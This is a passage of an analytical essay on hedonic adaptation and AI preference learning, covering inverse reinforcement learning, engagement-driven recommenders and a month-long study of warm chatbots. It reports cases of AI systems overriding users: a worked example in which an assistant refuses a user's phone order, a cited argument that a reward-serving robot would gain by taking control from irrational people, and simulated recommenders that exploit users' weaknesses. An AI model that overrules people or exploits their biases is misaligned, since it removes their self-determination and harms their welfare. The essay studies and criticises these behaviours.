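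The assistant can search for her, checking the listings every night and telling her when something better comes up, without anyone being discontented. The simulations give this some support. The agents there explored poorly, relying on random moves, and discontent made up for that. In the ten-option test with fixed payoffs, an agent with rising aspirations scored 4,796 and the plain agent 4,384, but an algorithm with no aspirations scored highest, at 4,876, by giving extra credit to options it had rarely tried. That algorithm lost its lead when the payoffs instead changed suddenly halfway through, because it wasn't designed to handle such changes. A deliberate search can therefore replace discontent, provided it keeps checking for changes.

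However, the assistant can't do all the exploring. It can find the woman a pottery class, but she has to go to find out whether she likes pottery, and she may not bother if every evening on the balcony is still as good as the first. She might also turn down a better flat that the assistant finds, although she could instead take the assistant's word that it's better and be happy in both the old flat and the new one.

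Removing adaptation would also cause a problem for a value learner that relies on her feelings. If her feelings never faded, she might stay near the ceiling that Gregory describes, and the assistant could then no longer tell from her ratings which changes were improvements. It would have to ask her to compare things directly. That seems manageable, and a comparison is better evidence about *v*.

How much discontent is worth having also depends on how often the woman's world changes. An agent whose food never moves gains nothing from restlessness once it has found the food. Dubey and colleagues draw a similar lesson for people, suggesting that they aim high in bad circumstances and rein in their aspirations when things are good. They also imagine a controller that keeps an agent happy once it performs well enough. An assistant could do this for the woman if she wanted it to.

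### People who are nearly always happy

Some people already live with very little distress. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov et al., 2019) describes a Scottish woman who came to doctors' attention at 66, when she needed almost no pain relief after hand surgery. She had a rare deletion in a stretch of DNA that the researchers named *FAAH-OUT*, along with a common variant of the neighbouring gene. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide, a cannabis-like substance that the body makes, than that of a comparison group.

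She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. Habib and colleagues call her talkative, happy and optimistic. She was married with two children, and fit and active apart from arthritis. Her case is evidence that people don't need ordinary amounts of misery to function.

But she often noticed a burn only when she smelled her own flesh, and her hip had badly degenerated without hurting. She also reported long-standing memory lapses, such as losing words mid-sentence. Some of these problems come from missing pain rather than from high spirits, and her case doesn't let us separate the two. It is also a single case, identified when she had hand surgery at 66, and someone with the same genes who had died young from an unnoticed injury would not have been identified that way.

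More importantly, her doctors didn't measure how quickly she got used to things. Like the hyperthymic people whom Pearce's supporters cite, she is evidence about a high set point. She may well have lost interest in a new kitchen as fast as anyone else. Her life gives some reason to think that raising the set point needn't ruin a person, but we can learn very little from it about slowing adaptation.

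Mania is a more worrying comparison. People in a manic episode may feel elated for days, and often spend money they don't have or start projects they can't finish. Dubey and colleagues mention theories in which mood is a running average of recent surprises, so a learner can use a good mood as evidence that its surroundings are improving. If the mood stays high when nothing is improving, the learner will expect too much of whatever it tries next. On that account, a good mood is dangerous when the learner mistakes it for evidence of progress, which need not happen with steady, lifelong cheerfulness.

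Prolonged delight in a flat might mislead the woman, however. In the first month, she can tell from her delight that this home is better than she is used to. If an assistant kept the feeling going for five years and she still read it the same way, she might conclude that her life kept improving, and borrow accordingly. Nobody has tested this in people, but Dubey and colleagues warn that an agent's learned values can mislead it if the settings of its subjective reward change partway through its life. After decades of learning what her delight means, the woman would have to learn it again.

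## Whether behaviour can show if adaptation is a preference

An assistant could work out what adaptation does for the woman in the flat and still not know whether she wants it. Her ratings won't show whether she does, since she would give the same ones whether she cared about *h* or *v*. Her choices look like more promising evidence, because choosing one thing means giving up another.

Inverse reinforcement learning treats choices as evidence of what a person wants. The learner guesses a reward function, works out how someone with that reward would behave, and adjusts the guess until the predicted behaviour matches what the person did. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The project improved the quality of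 recommended routes by 16–24%.

A driver who takes the hilly road probably has a reason, but it is harder to tell whether someone who keeps replacing a working phone is showing a preference or a defect.

### One new phone a year

Suppose a man has bought the latest phone every September for six years. The money he spends on each phone would otherwise have brought him 5 units of benefit. At least three explanations fit his purchases.

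He may love novelty and know that exploring a new phone is worth 6 units to him in its first year and nothing after that. Since 6 is more than 5, he buys the phone.

Or he may just want a good phone, and fail to foresee that he'll get used to it. Each model is really only 1 unit a year better for him than the one before. But he is excited in the shop and expects the excitement to last (the projection bias described earlier), so he thinks the new phone is 6 units better. By the next September the excitement has gone, he blames the phone, and he buys another.

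Or he may want to feel happy and understand exactly how he gets that feeling. Any new phone lifts his mood by 6 units for a year, no matter how long he has waited for it, and then he gets used to it. He has found nothing cheaper that works as well.

| What he wants | How well he plans | What his assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Without mistakes | Order the phone, and look for other new things to explore |
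| A good phone | Doesn't foresee adaptation | Warn him, and suggest keeping each phone for three years |
| Felt happiness | Foresees adaptation | Order the phone, but look for cheaper pleasures or ways to make this one last |

If he wants a good phone, no replacement interval gives him a smaller average yearly loss than three years. He pays 5 units for each phone, then loses 1 unit in its second year and 2 in its third because it is out of date. His total loss is 8 units over three years, compared with 15 if he buys every September.

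### Why watching him for longer doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why a longer record wouldn't decide between accounts like these. They describe a person with a reward function *R*, which is what he wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and includes all his biases. Together they produce his behaviour, π:

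*p*(*R*) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann then suppose the learner knows exactly what the man would do in every possible situation, so further observation could teach it nothing. Even so, it can't rule out any reward function, because for every *R* there is some planner that leads to the same behaviour. The proof uses a planner that ignores *R* and always outputs π. With a planner like that, the man might long to live without any possessions and still buy phones in September.

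An assistant that acts on a guess about *R* could therefore do very badly. Whatever it does, some reward function fits all the evidence and gives it at least half the worst possible regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best it could have done.

A natural response is to prefer simple explanations, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that some absurd ones are very short. For the phone buyer, these would be:

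- He wants nothing, and his planner makes him buy phones anyway.
- He wants to do whatever he in fact does, and his planner always takes the most rewarding action available.
- He wants to avoid whatever he in fact does, and his planner always takes the worst action available.

Each of these needs only a few lines of code on top of a description of his behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter, because it has to generate that behaviour. Reversing both the wants and the planner in any sensible explanation also gives another that generates the same behaviour and is about as short.

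Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is longer than the absurd ones. It would have to include facts such as how much an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate, and why it sways them less for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person.

A sceptic can reply that this shows only that the sensible explanation is long. If something in the man's brain represents wants and plans, describing those wants and plans might be the shortest way to describe his behaviour. Physicists don't usually conclude that simplicity is useless just because they could write down an absurd law that lists everything that has ever happened. This is a fair objection to the claim about length, but it doesn't address the mirror images, whose programs are almost identical to those of the originals.

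Simplicity doesn't help much in choosing between the three plausible accounts of the phone buyer either. "He likes new phones" is shorter than an account that includes both a want and a mistake, so a learner weighted towards short explanations will probably tend to treat habits as values.

The learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must share many of these, since they often agree about when a friend is being foolish. But a machine that starts without any can't learn them by watching people, however long it watches.

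### Early work on biased agents

Some researchers had already begun to build in such assumptions. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) wrote a program that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. The main bias was a tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards, which makes someone take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days.

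In their examples, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. In another test, someone eats doughnuts on two trips out of three and takes Beth's detour to the café on the other. A learner that assumes no bias infers a preference for doughnuts and must treat the café trip as noise. The program gave a 59% chance that the person preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café.

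Those figures are close to even odds, and the program knew in advance which bias to look for. The best measure of its success was agreement with human judges, a standard Evans and colleagues wanted later work to replace. When they asked people to explain Alice's lapse, one rival explanation was that she wanted variety, which is much like the question about the phones. People found temptation more plausible, but they had already seen her go to the café twice, and there is no such hint in six Septembers of phone purchases.

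Rawat and Rust report that there is still relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who plan imperfectly, or on telling whether their poor choices come from bad planning or false beliefs.

### Evidence that could separate the accounts

With a few ordinary assumptions, such as that people tend to regret their mistakes, the three accounts of the phone buyer predict different things:

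| | Loves novelty | Wants a good phone, misjudges | Wants felt happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One excellent phone now, or three modest upgrades over three years? | Upgrades | Excellent phone | Upgrades |
| Would he pay to keep an old phone exciting? | No | No, he sees no need | Yes |
| Would he bind himself to keep a phone for three years? | No | No, he sees no need | No |
| Does he regret the purchase by spring? | No | Yes | No |
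| Does he still buy after seeing how fast his last six phones lost their appeal? | Yes | No | Yes |

Choices between schedules, such as one excellent phone or three upgrades, seem an obvious place to start. The woman's two ten-month plans separated *h* from *v*, but only because the calculation stopped at month ten. Suppose she looks ahead without limit and gives each month 90% of the weight of the month before. With α = 0.5 and a starting baseline of zero, the weighted totals are:

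| Plan | Total *v* | Total *h* |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 4 and keep it | 40 | 7.27 |
| Gain 4 for one month, then go back | 4 | 0.73 |
| Gain another half a point every month, for ever | 50 | 9.09 |

Total *h* is always 2/11 of total *v*. If γ is the weight on next month relative to this one, the general rule is

total *h* = total *v* × (1 − γ) / (1 − γ + αγ)

So a woman who cared only about felt happiness would rank every plan as she would if she cared only about her circumstances. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains the underlying ambiguity. Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour fixes a reward function only up to a term that depends on the state they are in. For any function Φ of a person's situation, adding γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to the reward changes none of their choices. In the model of the flat, *h* differs from 2/11 of *v* by such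 a term, with Φ equal to about 1.8*b*.

Schedules become informative if there is a known end date, or if feelings level off, as the phone buyer's do when he gets the same lift from any new phone. Comparing the flat with something she never gets used to doesn't help much, because she would give up less for the flat either if she cared only about *h* or if she cared about *v* but didn't value housing very highly.

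Whether someone would pay to slow adaptation is a better test. Rawat and Rust mention a proof that one can identify a rational person's reward function, up to a constant, by observing the person in two environments that change in sufficiently different ways. A technique that lowered α would create a second environment of roughly this kind. If α fell from 0.5 to 0.1, keeping the flat would bring a total *h* of 21 instead of 7, while total *v* would stay at 40. She would pay for the technique if she cared about *h*, but not if she cared only about *v*.

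A refusal is weaker evidence, because she might distrust the technique or misjudge what it would do for her, as people did when they declined breaks in a massage. She might also be willing to pay because she wrongly predicts what lasting delight would be like. Observing her in more environments doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a person can be irrational in all of them.

Commitment devices, like the smokers' savings accounts, show that a person's present and future wishes conflict, but not which is the real one. If the phone buyer signed a contract with a penalty for upgrading early, none of the three accounts of his behaviour would fit, and the assistant should consider whether he is tempted as Beth is. If he never signs one, that is weak evidence that he is content, because he may not foresee that his pleasure in a new phone will fade, and so see no reason to sign.

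Regret is usually a sign of a mistake, but he might regret the bill and not the phone, or say he regrets the purchase because that sounds sensible. He could make the same mistake six times, even after learning that the excitement wears off, because he might not think of this in the shop. Wang, Novemsky and Dhar (2009) found in *Anticipating Adaptation to Products* that buyers often have correct beliefs about how enjoyment of a product fades but don't think of them when deciding.

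Wang and colleagues found that prompting people to consider how long they would own a product could bring those beliefs to mind, and that the beliefs then influenced their choices. So the assistant could show him in August that each of his last six phones had stopped pleasing him by Christmas, and see what he does. This is probably the most useful test, because it takes little effort and helps him even if the assistant learns nothing.

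It still has weaknesses. He might wait only because the reminder sounded like disapproval. If he buys anyway, the assistant can't tell whether he loves novelty or wants the lift in mood. He may also have a strong desire that knowledge doesn't weaken, as some drug users do.

The remaining option is to look beyond behaviour, at how a person decides. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob, whose confident play suggests a very strong hand. She calls his bet. She may want his money and expect to win because the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see which calculation she ran, provided the labels in the code meant what they seemed to mean. Nobody can yet read a phone buyer's brain that way, so his assistant has to ask him for his reasons.

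### When answers change without a visible cause

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues show in *Moral Change or Noise?* how hard it is to interpret a change in someone's choices, even under controlled conditions. They asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, such as years of life to be gained, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these came up twice in every session.

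On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison 6–20% of the time, and more often when it was difficult. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, to see whether the person's way of deciding had changed. They sorted people by whether they were steadier than the median:

| | Steady way of deciding | Shifting way of deciding |
|---|---|---|
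| Steady answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Shifting answers | 55 people | 153 people |

The 153 people who shifted in both respects were harder for AI models to predict. A neural network trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the 147 steadiest people. Its predictions for this group also tended to get worse over time.

Even the steadiest people relied more and more on the features that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired and taking short cuts, or they may have been working out what they really thought. In the second case, an AI should follow their later answers. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices can't show which explanation is right, and that researchers need to collect people's reasons too.

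The study covers only days and doesn't examine adaptation. But if 60 comparisons a session aren't enough to distinguish fatigue from reflection, one purchase a year is unlikely to be enough to distinguish boredom with a phone from a considered taste for new ones.

### The cost of each mistake

An assistant can override a person by treating a value as a bias, or entrench a bias by treating it as a value. Suppose the phone buyer's assistant controls his orders and must choose whether to buy him a new phone every year or every three years. If he loves novelty, he loses two thirds of a unit a year by waiting, because he gets his net gain of 1 only every third September. If he wants a good phone and misjudges, buying every year leaves him 7/3 units a year worse off than waiting.

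An assistant that minimised the expected loss would therefore make him wait whenever it estimated more than a 2 in 9 chance that he was misjudging. It could be 75% sure that he loves new phones and still refuse to order one. The figures are invented, but any assistant that counts only these losses will overrule people who are probably right when the possible mistake is serious enough.

Armstrong and Mindermann similarly conclude, on theoretical grounds, that a robot that served only a person's inferred reward would gain by taking control from anyone who wasn't fully rational. They add that their framework doesn't yet capture self-determination. An assistant for the phone buyer should treat overruling him as bad in itself. It hardly needs to overrule him, since it can show him his record and let him order the phone.

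Entrenching a bias is harder to notice. If the assistant decides that he values annual upgrades and orders them automatically, he no longer has a chance each September to reconsider. A naive learner may then count its own orders as further evidence that he likes new phones. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative adverts and concludes from their purchases that they like the products.

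### Whether an AI should learn people's weaknesses

If behaviour results from both wants and mistakes, one way to identify the wants is to study the mistakes thoroughly and subtract them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn against this in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*. A system with its own goals that knows only what people want has to offer them something they value in return for their cooperation, whereas one that knows only their irrationalities has to exploit them.

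They illustrate this with a simulated recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and earns a reward only if the user watches to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that work on irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The chance of a full viewing is

*e*^(−*D*² − *E*²)

where *D* is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and *E* is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. The user benefits only from a small *D*. Watching is worth 10 − 100*D*² compared with doing something else, so a poor match leaves the user worse off.

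| Recommender | Videos watched to the end | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Knows preferences and irrationalities, seeks full viewings | 77% | about −2.4 |
| Picks the video that best fits the user's preferences | 46% | about +3 |

A recommender optimised for full viewings did the least harm at first when it started with only the user's preferences, but did more as it learned the user's weaknesses. When it started with only the weaknesses, it did the most harm at first, then less as it learned the preferences. The results in both cases moved towards −2.4.

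The simulation makes preferences and irrationalities equally good at predicting what people will watch but assumes that only preferences matter to their welfare, so it is no surprise that knowing the irrationalities does more harm. The results also suggest that the recommender's goal matters more than what it knows at the start, since knowing the user's preferences gave only temporary protection. *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* (Armstrong, 2022) therefore seems to go too far in extending its advice to AIs at every level of alignment. For example, a well-meaning assistant couldn't warn the phone buyer that he underestimates adaptation if it didn't know that he does.

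Gorman and Armstrong would rather have AI systems learn values directly than learn people's biases and then infer values from behaviour. The assistant could sensibly ask the man what he hopes a new phone will do for him, but he can't report a mistake he hasn't noticed. To catch such a mistake, the assistant needs a record of how long his phones usually please him. A phone company could use the same record to time its next offer, so he has good reason to want an assistant that keeps it private.

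## Whether engagement-driven systems turn adaptation into escalation

The woman in the flat browses property listings on an app most evenings. Software called a recommender picks which listings each user sees. The company that runs the app earns money from adverts, so it trains the recommender to maximise engagement (clicks, minutes and return visits). If she gets used to the flats it shows her, the recommender may learn to show her grander ones, newer ones or just more of them. Critics have long suspected that video feeds do something similar.

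### How a fading response could push a feed upwards

The model of the flat also works for her evenings on the app. Let *v* be how impressive a listing is and *b* her baseline, which is how impressive she has come to expect listings to be. Her response is *v* − *b*, and each evening *b* moves halfway to *v*. Suppose she scrolls past any listing more than 4 points above *b* because it looks absurdly expensive.

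On the first evening, a 4-point flat gets the best response. By the second evening her baseline is 2, so the same flat gets a response of 2 and a 6-point flat gets 4. A recommender that only ever picks the most engaging listing for tonight will therefore go up by 2 points every evening. Nobody has to plan this. (Whether a system can also gain by deliberately changing what its users like depends on its objective.)

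The recommender could instead rotate among kinds of home, such as lofts, cottages and houseboats. Suppose she has a separate baseline for each kind, and each baseline halves every evening the app doesn't show her that kind.

| | Evening 1 | Evening 2 | Evening 3 | Evening 4 | Evening 5 | Evening 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of flat, her response | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
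| Ever grander flats, how impressive | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Ever grander flats, her response | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two kinds of home in turn, her response | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2.75 | 2.67 |
| Four kinds of home in turn, her response | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.75 | 3.73 |

With four kinds of home, variety works nearly as well as escalation, and no listing is worth more than 4 points. She probably enjoys the variety, too. Escalation is worse for her if looking at flats also changes how she judges her own. After ten evenings of increasingly grand listings, her baseline is 20, and a flat worth 4 will seem very poor.

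She might also start looking for grander flats on her own, perhaps after a pay rise. The app's records would then look much the same as if the recommender had led her to them. To tell the difference, a researcher needs to know what she would have looked at without the recommendations.

The mechanism also works only if her engagement falls as her enjoyment fades. Clicks and visits are mainly evidence of wanting, not enjoyment. If she still opens the app every night out of habit but enjoys it less, the recommender gets no signal to change what it recommends. Adaptation then leads to a dull habit rather than escalation, and that habit may be no better for her.

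### Tastes that return to a baseline

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, made an early attempt to write down how a feed changes people's tastes. In their simulations, a user's tastes and each item are lists of numbers, and she rates an item more highly the better the two lists match. Her tastes then shift a little after every recommendation. Two of their rules are:

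hedonic adaptation: change in tastes = speed × (baseline tastes − current tastes)

mere exposure: change in tastes = speed × (item shown − current tastes)

Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. Under that rule, a feed that keeps showing a viewer horror films gradually turns her into a horror fan. The adaptation rule doesn't allow this, because her interest moves back toward her baseline whatever the feed shows her. If her interest in horror is 3, her baseline is 1 and the adaptation speed is 0.1, her interest falls to 2.8 and then 2.62.

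In the simulations, adaptation alone brought users back to their baseline under every recommender. But the equation for adaptation doesn't include the item shown, so this result was built into the model and isn't evidence about people. The rule also resembles a set point more than a treadmill. In the model of the flat, the baseline rises with what the woman gets, whereas here it stays fixed and the user's tastes return to it. A recommender therefore gains nothing lasting by showing her stronger material. Escalation also requires her expectations to rise with what she sees, or her tastes to move towards it.

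A third rule comes closer to modelling rising expectations. Users' tastes move towards items that beat the running average of their past ratings and away from items that fall short. When the recommender always picked the item with the highest predicted rating, a user's enthusiasm for it grew until her expectations caught up. After a slight disappointment, she lost interest in nearly everything, and then the cycle began again with something new. So rising expectations can lead to boredom instead of escalation. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such cycles, and they didn't test any of their rules on a real feed.

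They also proved that tastes stay within limits under all three rules, and criticised earlier models in which a feed could make someone's interest in a topic grow without limit. Their most useful result came from a recommender that showed only items in the direction the user's tastes had just moved. With users who followed the mere-exposure rule, it beat a standard recommender on both engagement and diversity, because it changed their tastes faster. The woman's app could therefore show her a wide range of homes and still be steering her tastes, so counting topics isn't enough to establish that variety is harmless.

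There is some evidence that people tire of the kind of content feeds supply, though most of it covers very short periods. In experiments that Curmei and colleagues review, happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between the ten-second and one-minute marks. Happiness with a sticker fell by 4.5 points in three days.

Users can also resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models someone who clicks less whenever her opinion has moved too far from where it started. Suppose she has no friends influencing her, she starts at 0, the feed always recommends 1, and each new opinion is 40% her original one, 40% her latest one and 20% the recommendation. If she always clicks, her opinion settles at one third. If she stops clicking, its distance from 0 halves at every step. Clicking less would work well for someone who remembers what she used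 to think, but people who drift slowly may not notice that they have moved.

### What happens on YouTube and other feeds

Around 2011 or 2012, YouTube changed the main target of its recommender from clicks to watch time and session length. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe two explanations. Targeting clicks had rewarded misleading titles, and longer sessions brought in more advertising. Both are probably true. Researchers still disagree about whether watch time reflects what viewers value or favours videos they keep watching but don't value afterwards.

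In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci proposed that YouTube was promoting increasingly extreme videos to keep people watching. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) reviews the research that followed. In 2019 Ledwich and Zaitsev found that the algorithm tended to favour mainstream channels over fringe ones. A large audit in 2020 traced paths through YouTube's recommendations that could lead a viewer to extremist content. In 2021, researchers using large-scale browsing data found that most viewers of extreme videos reached them directly or through links on other sites, not through recommendations. Later work also emphasised subscriptions.

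These findings are compatible because a path to extreme videos can exist even if few people follow it, and those who do watch such videos may have gone looking for them. The browsing data are better evidence of how people behave, and they count against the idea that YouTube's recommender is the main route to extreme content. They don't rule out that the recommender leads some people there, and they are less informative about milder escalation, such as from cookery videos to eating contests.

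Many audits use simulated users, which are scripts that open a platform and record what it offers. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), for example, scripts with no viewing history opened YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign, then followed four more videos through autoplay. This method isolates the recommender because the scripts have no tastes of their own. But it can't test whether adaptation drives escalation, because scripts don't get bored and five videos are too few to show what happens to a person over a year.

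Results from Twitter are also mixed. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Bandy and Diakopoulos found in 2021 that Twitter's algorithmic feed showed simulated users more niche partisan accounts and fewer bipartisan ones. But in a 2024 audit of its friend recommender, simulated users that followed the suggestions built less uniform networks than those that ignored them.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a short-video platform that wanted its users to sleep more. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted the ranking of short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed, for a randomly chosen group of users, and left other users' feeds alone. The first group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its overall use by 2.18%. The increase continued for several weeks after the campaign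 ended.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign revealed demand that the recommender had not detected. The recommender had shown some users few celebrity videos, so it had little data showing that they liked such videos. When these users responded to the reminders, the recommender learned from the new data and kept showing them related videos. The experiment is strong evidence that the campaign increased use. Their explanation for the increase is less certain, but it fits later changes in what the feed showed.

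This did not require anyone's response to fade. The feed took up more of people's nights because it showed them something they liked, so rising use is not by itself evidence of adaptation. The experiment also illustrates a risk for well-intentioned assistants. If the woman's app told her to stop looking at flats, and she lingered over the message because of the pretty kitchen in the background, a naive recommender would show her more kitchens.

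To show that adaptation drives escalation, a study would have to follow the same people, find that their response to the old content had faded, and then show that the recommender had replaced it with something stronger. The audits and the sleep experiment don't do all of this. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence that it is common is weak.

### When people say what they want from a feed

The evidence is better that feeds built for engagement differ from the feeds people say they want. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared news feeds that young adults curated for themselves with a feed that maximised engagement. The participants' rankings overlapped with the engagement feed's ranking even less than random orderings did. The top of the engagement feed also did poorly on trustworthiness.

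*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found a milder gap than in the news feed, which went against people's choices. Participants chose which values they wanted their feeds to promote, and the software reordered the posts to match. The new order had no correlation with the engagement-based order, so the engagement-based feed was unrelated to the values people chose.

People might simply be describing the feed of someone more serious than they are. One way to check is to let them use it. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants compared a baseline feed with one based on an interview about what they wanted:

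| How people specified their feed | Preferred the new feed | No preference | Preferred the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Structured form filled in by hand | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview made a difference, while the results for the form were consistent with no preference. This suggests that people know something about what they want that their clicks don't show, but need help to say it. Still, 29% preferred the baseline to a feed made from their own answers.

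*Bonsai* (2025), a project that lets people describe the feed they want in ordinary language, mentions studies in which people reported better well-being after quitting social media. This also suggests engagement is a poor guide to what is good for them.

None of this shows that adaptation causes the gap. On her first day using a feed, a person can click on gossip and wish she hadn't. To find out whether the gap grows as people get used to a feed, researchers would have to measure both engagement and stated preferences repeatedly, but these studies mostly compare feeds at one point in time.

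### Four weeks with a friendly AI

The best evidence about how people's responses change comes from research on chatbots. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied 3,534 British adults between April and June 2025. Of these, 2,028 signed up to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had one session and answered more questions about a month later.

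The researchers varied how hard the AI tried to form a relationship. A relationship-seeking AI jokes, expresses simulated emotions, claims to have lived through things and shows a personal interest in the user. In the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, they found a pattern that made such behaviour more likely. They added or subtracted measured amounts of this pattern, called a steering vector, to make five versions of the model, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1 (extremely warm). Unlike a written instruction, the setting was hard for users to override by asking the AI to behave differently.

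People were randomly assigned to one of the versions and to talk about either their emotional lives or British politics. Whether the AI remembered earlier conversations was also random. The table compares people who had either of the two warm versions with people who had either of the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What people reported | Average effect of a warm version | Change over the four weeks |
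|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) | Steady |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warmer versions |
| Feeling that the AI understood them | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warmer versions |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared only before and after |

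The gap between ratings of the warm and cold versions fell from 11 points to 4. Ratings of the warm versions dropped by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points by the twentieth, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points a session, or nearly 4. So about half of the narrowing came from people liking the colder AI more. The warm versions' loss of charm was real but small, and some of it may be rescaling, since people who talk to a charming AI every day may come to expect more charm.

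#### Wanting more and liking less

Kirk and colleagues call the sadness in the table separation distress. It grew by about 2 points a week on average, mainly because it rose in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, so part of it could be the ordinary sadness of something ending. At the end of the study, 44% of people chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. The odds of doing so were twice as high in the month-long study as in the single-conversation study, but people weren't randomly assigned between the two.

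Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by whether their liking for the AI and their distress at parting from it had gone up or down. Both went up for 45%. Another 23% liked the AI less but were more distressed at parting, which fits the pattern in addiction of wanting something more while liking it less. Some people would fall into that group by chance because individual ratings are noisy, so the comparison between the randomly assigned versions is more convincing. For every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When the conversations were also emotional, it was one more for every 11 people.

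After a month, the warm versions had no discernible effect on emotional health or on social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm AI, but that benefit also shrank. Those who discussed their emotions ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the emotional conversations replaced something more useful rather than doing direct harm.

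They acknowledge that novelty also fades and attachment deepens in a good marriage or friendship, so the combination need not be worrying. They worry because the feeling of being understood fell as well, whereas it tends to grow in a healthy relationship. That distinction is reasonable, though a month is a short time to judge a friendship. Many people probably feel less understood by their colleagues four weeks into a new job than they did on the first day.

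#### What this means for escalation

Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of single conversations. Kirk and colleagues infer that such ratings overstate how much people will later approve of relationship-seeking behaviour, especially how engaging they will find it. The randomised comparison supports this well. The warm versions' advantage in the first session was almost three times their advantage by the twentieth.

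People found the moderately warm version (+0.5) the most engaging and became most attached to it, while the warmest version put some of them off. A system that adjusted its warmth to maximise engagement would therefore stop increasing it at about +0.5, which counts against endless escalation.

But each person kept the same version for the whole month. Nobody tested whether people who had got used to +0.5 would then want +0.75, as we would expect if their tolerance were growing. The participants also earned £12 an hour, so their attendance is weak evidence of how often they would have opened the app for free. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, list tolerance among the possible effects of AI companions. A direct test would let some users raise the warmth themselves and record whether they kept raising it.

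AI models have become warmer. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model scored about +0.28 on their steering scale. Users' growing tolerance to warmth could have driven this trend, but developers could also have caused it by repeatedly training on users' first impressions, even if no user had adapted.

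### What the three views make of a fading charm

If adaptation is part of what people value, developers should let a chatbot's charm wear off. Kirk and colleagues' results partly support this view. The warm versions were never more helpful than the cold ones, and their advantage in engagement ratings shrank as the novelty faded. The later ratings seem better informed, so developers should give them more weight.

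But an engagement-driven feed also treats fading enjoyment as a preference, in this case for something stronger. Playing a song louder won't help a listener who is tired of it. Anyone who defends the view that adaptation is a preference therefore has to say what the person wants next, which fading enjoyment alone doesn't show.

The view that adaptation is a defect is hard to defend here. An assistant that kept every conversation as charming as the first would make people keener on something that had done them no measurable good. Losing interest may let them put it down and ring a friend. This doesn't count against prolonging the woman's delight in a flat that really is good for her. Wanting the AI more while liking it less, as the 23% did, is a better candidate for a defect. Becker and Murphy's rational addict would have foreseen this and allowed for it, but few people can foresee how they'll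 feel about a kind of companion they have never had.

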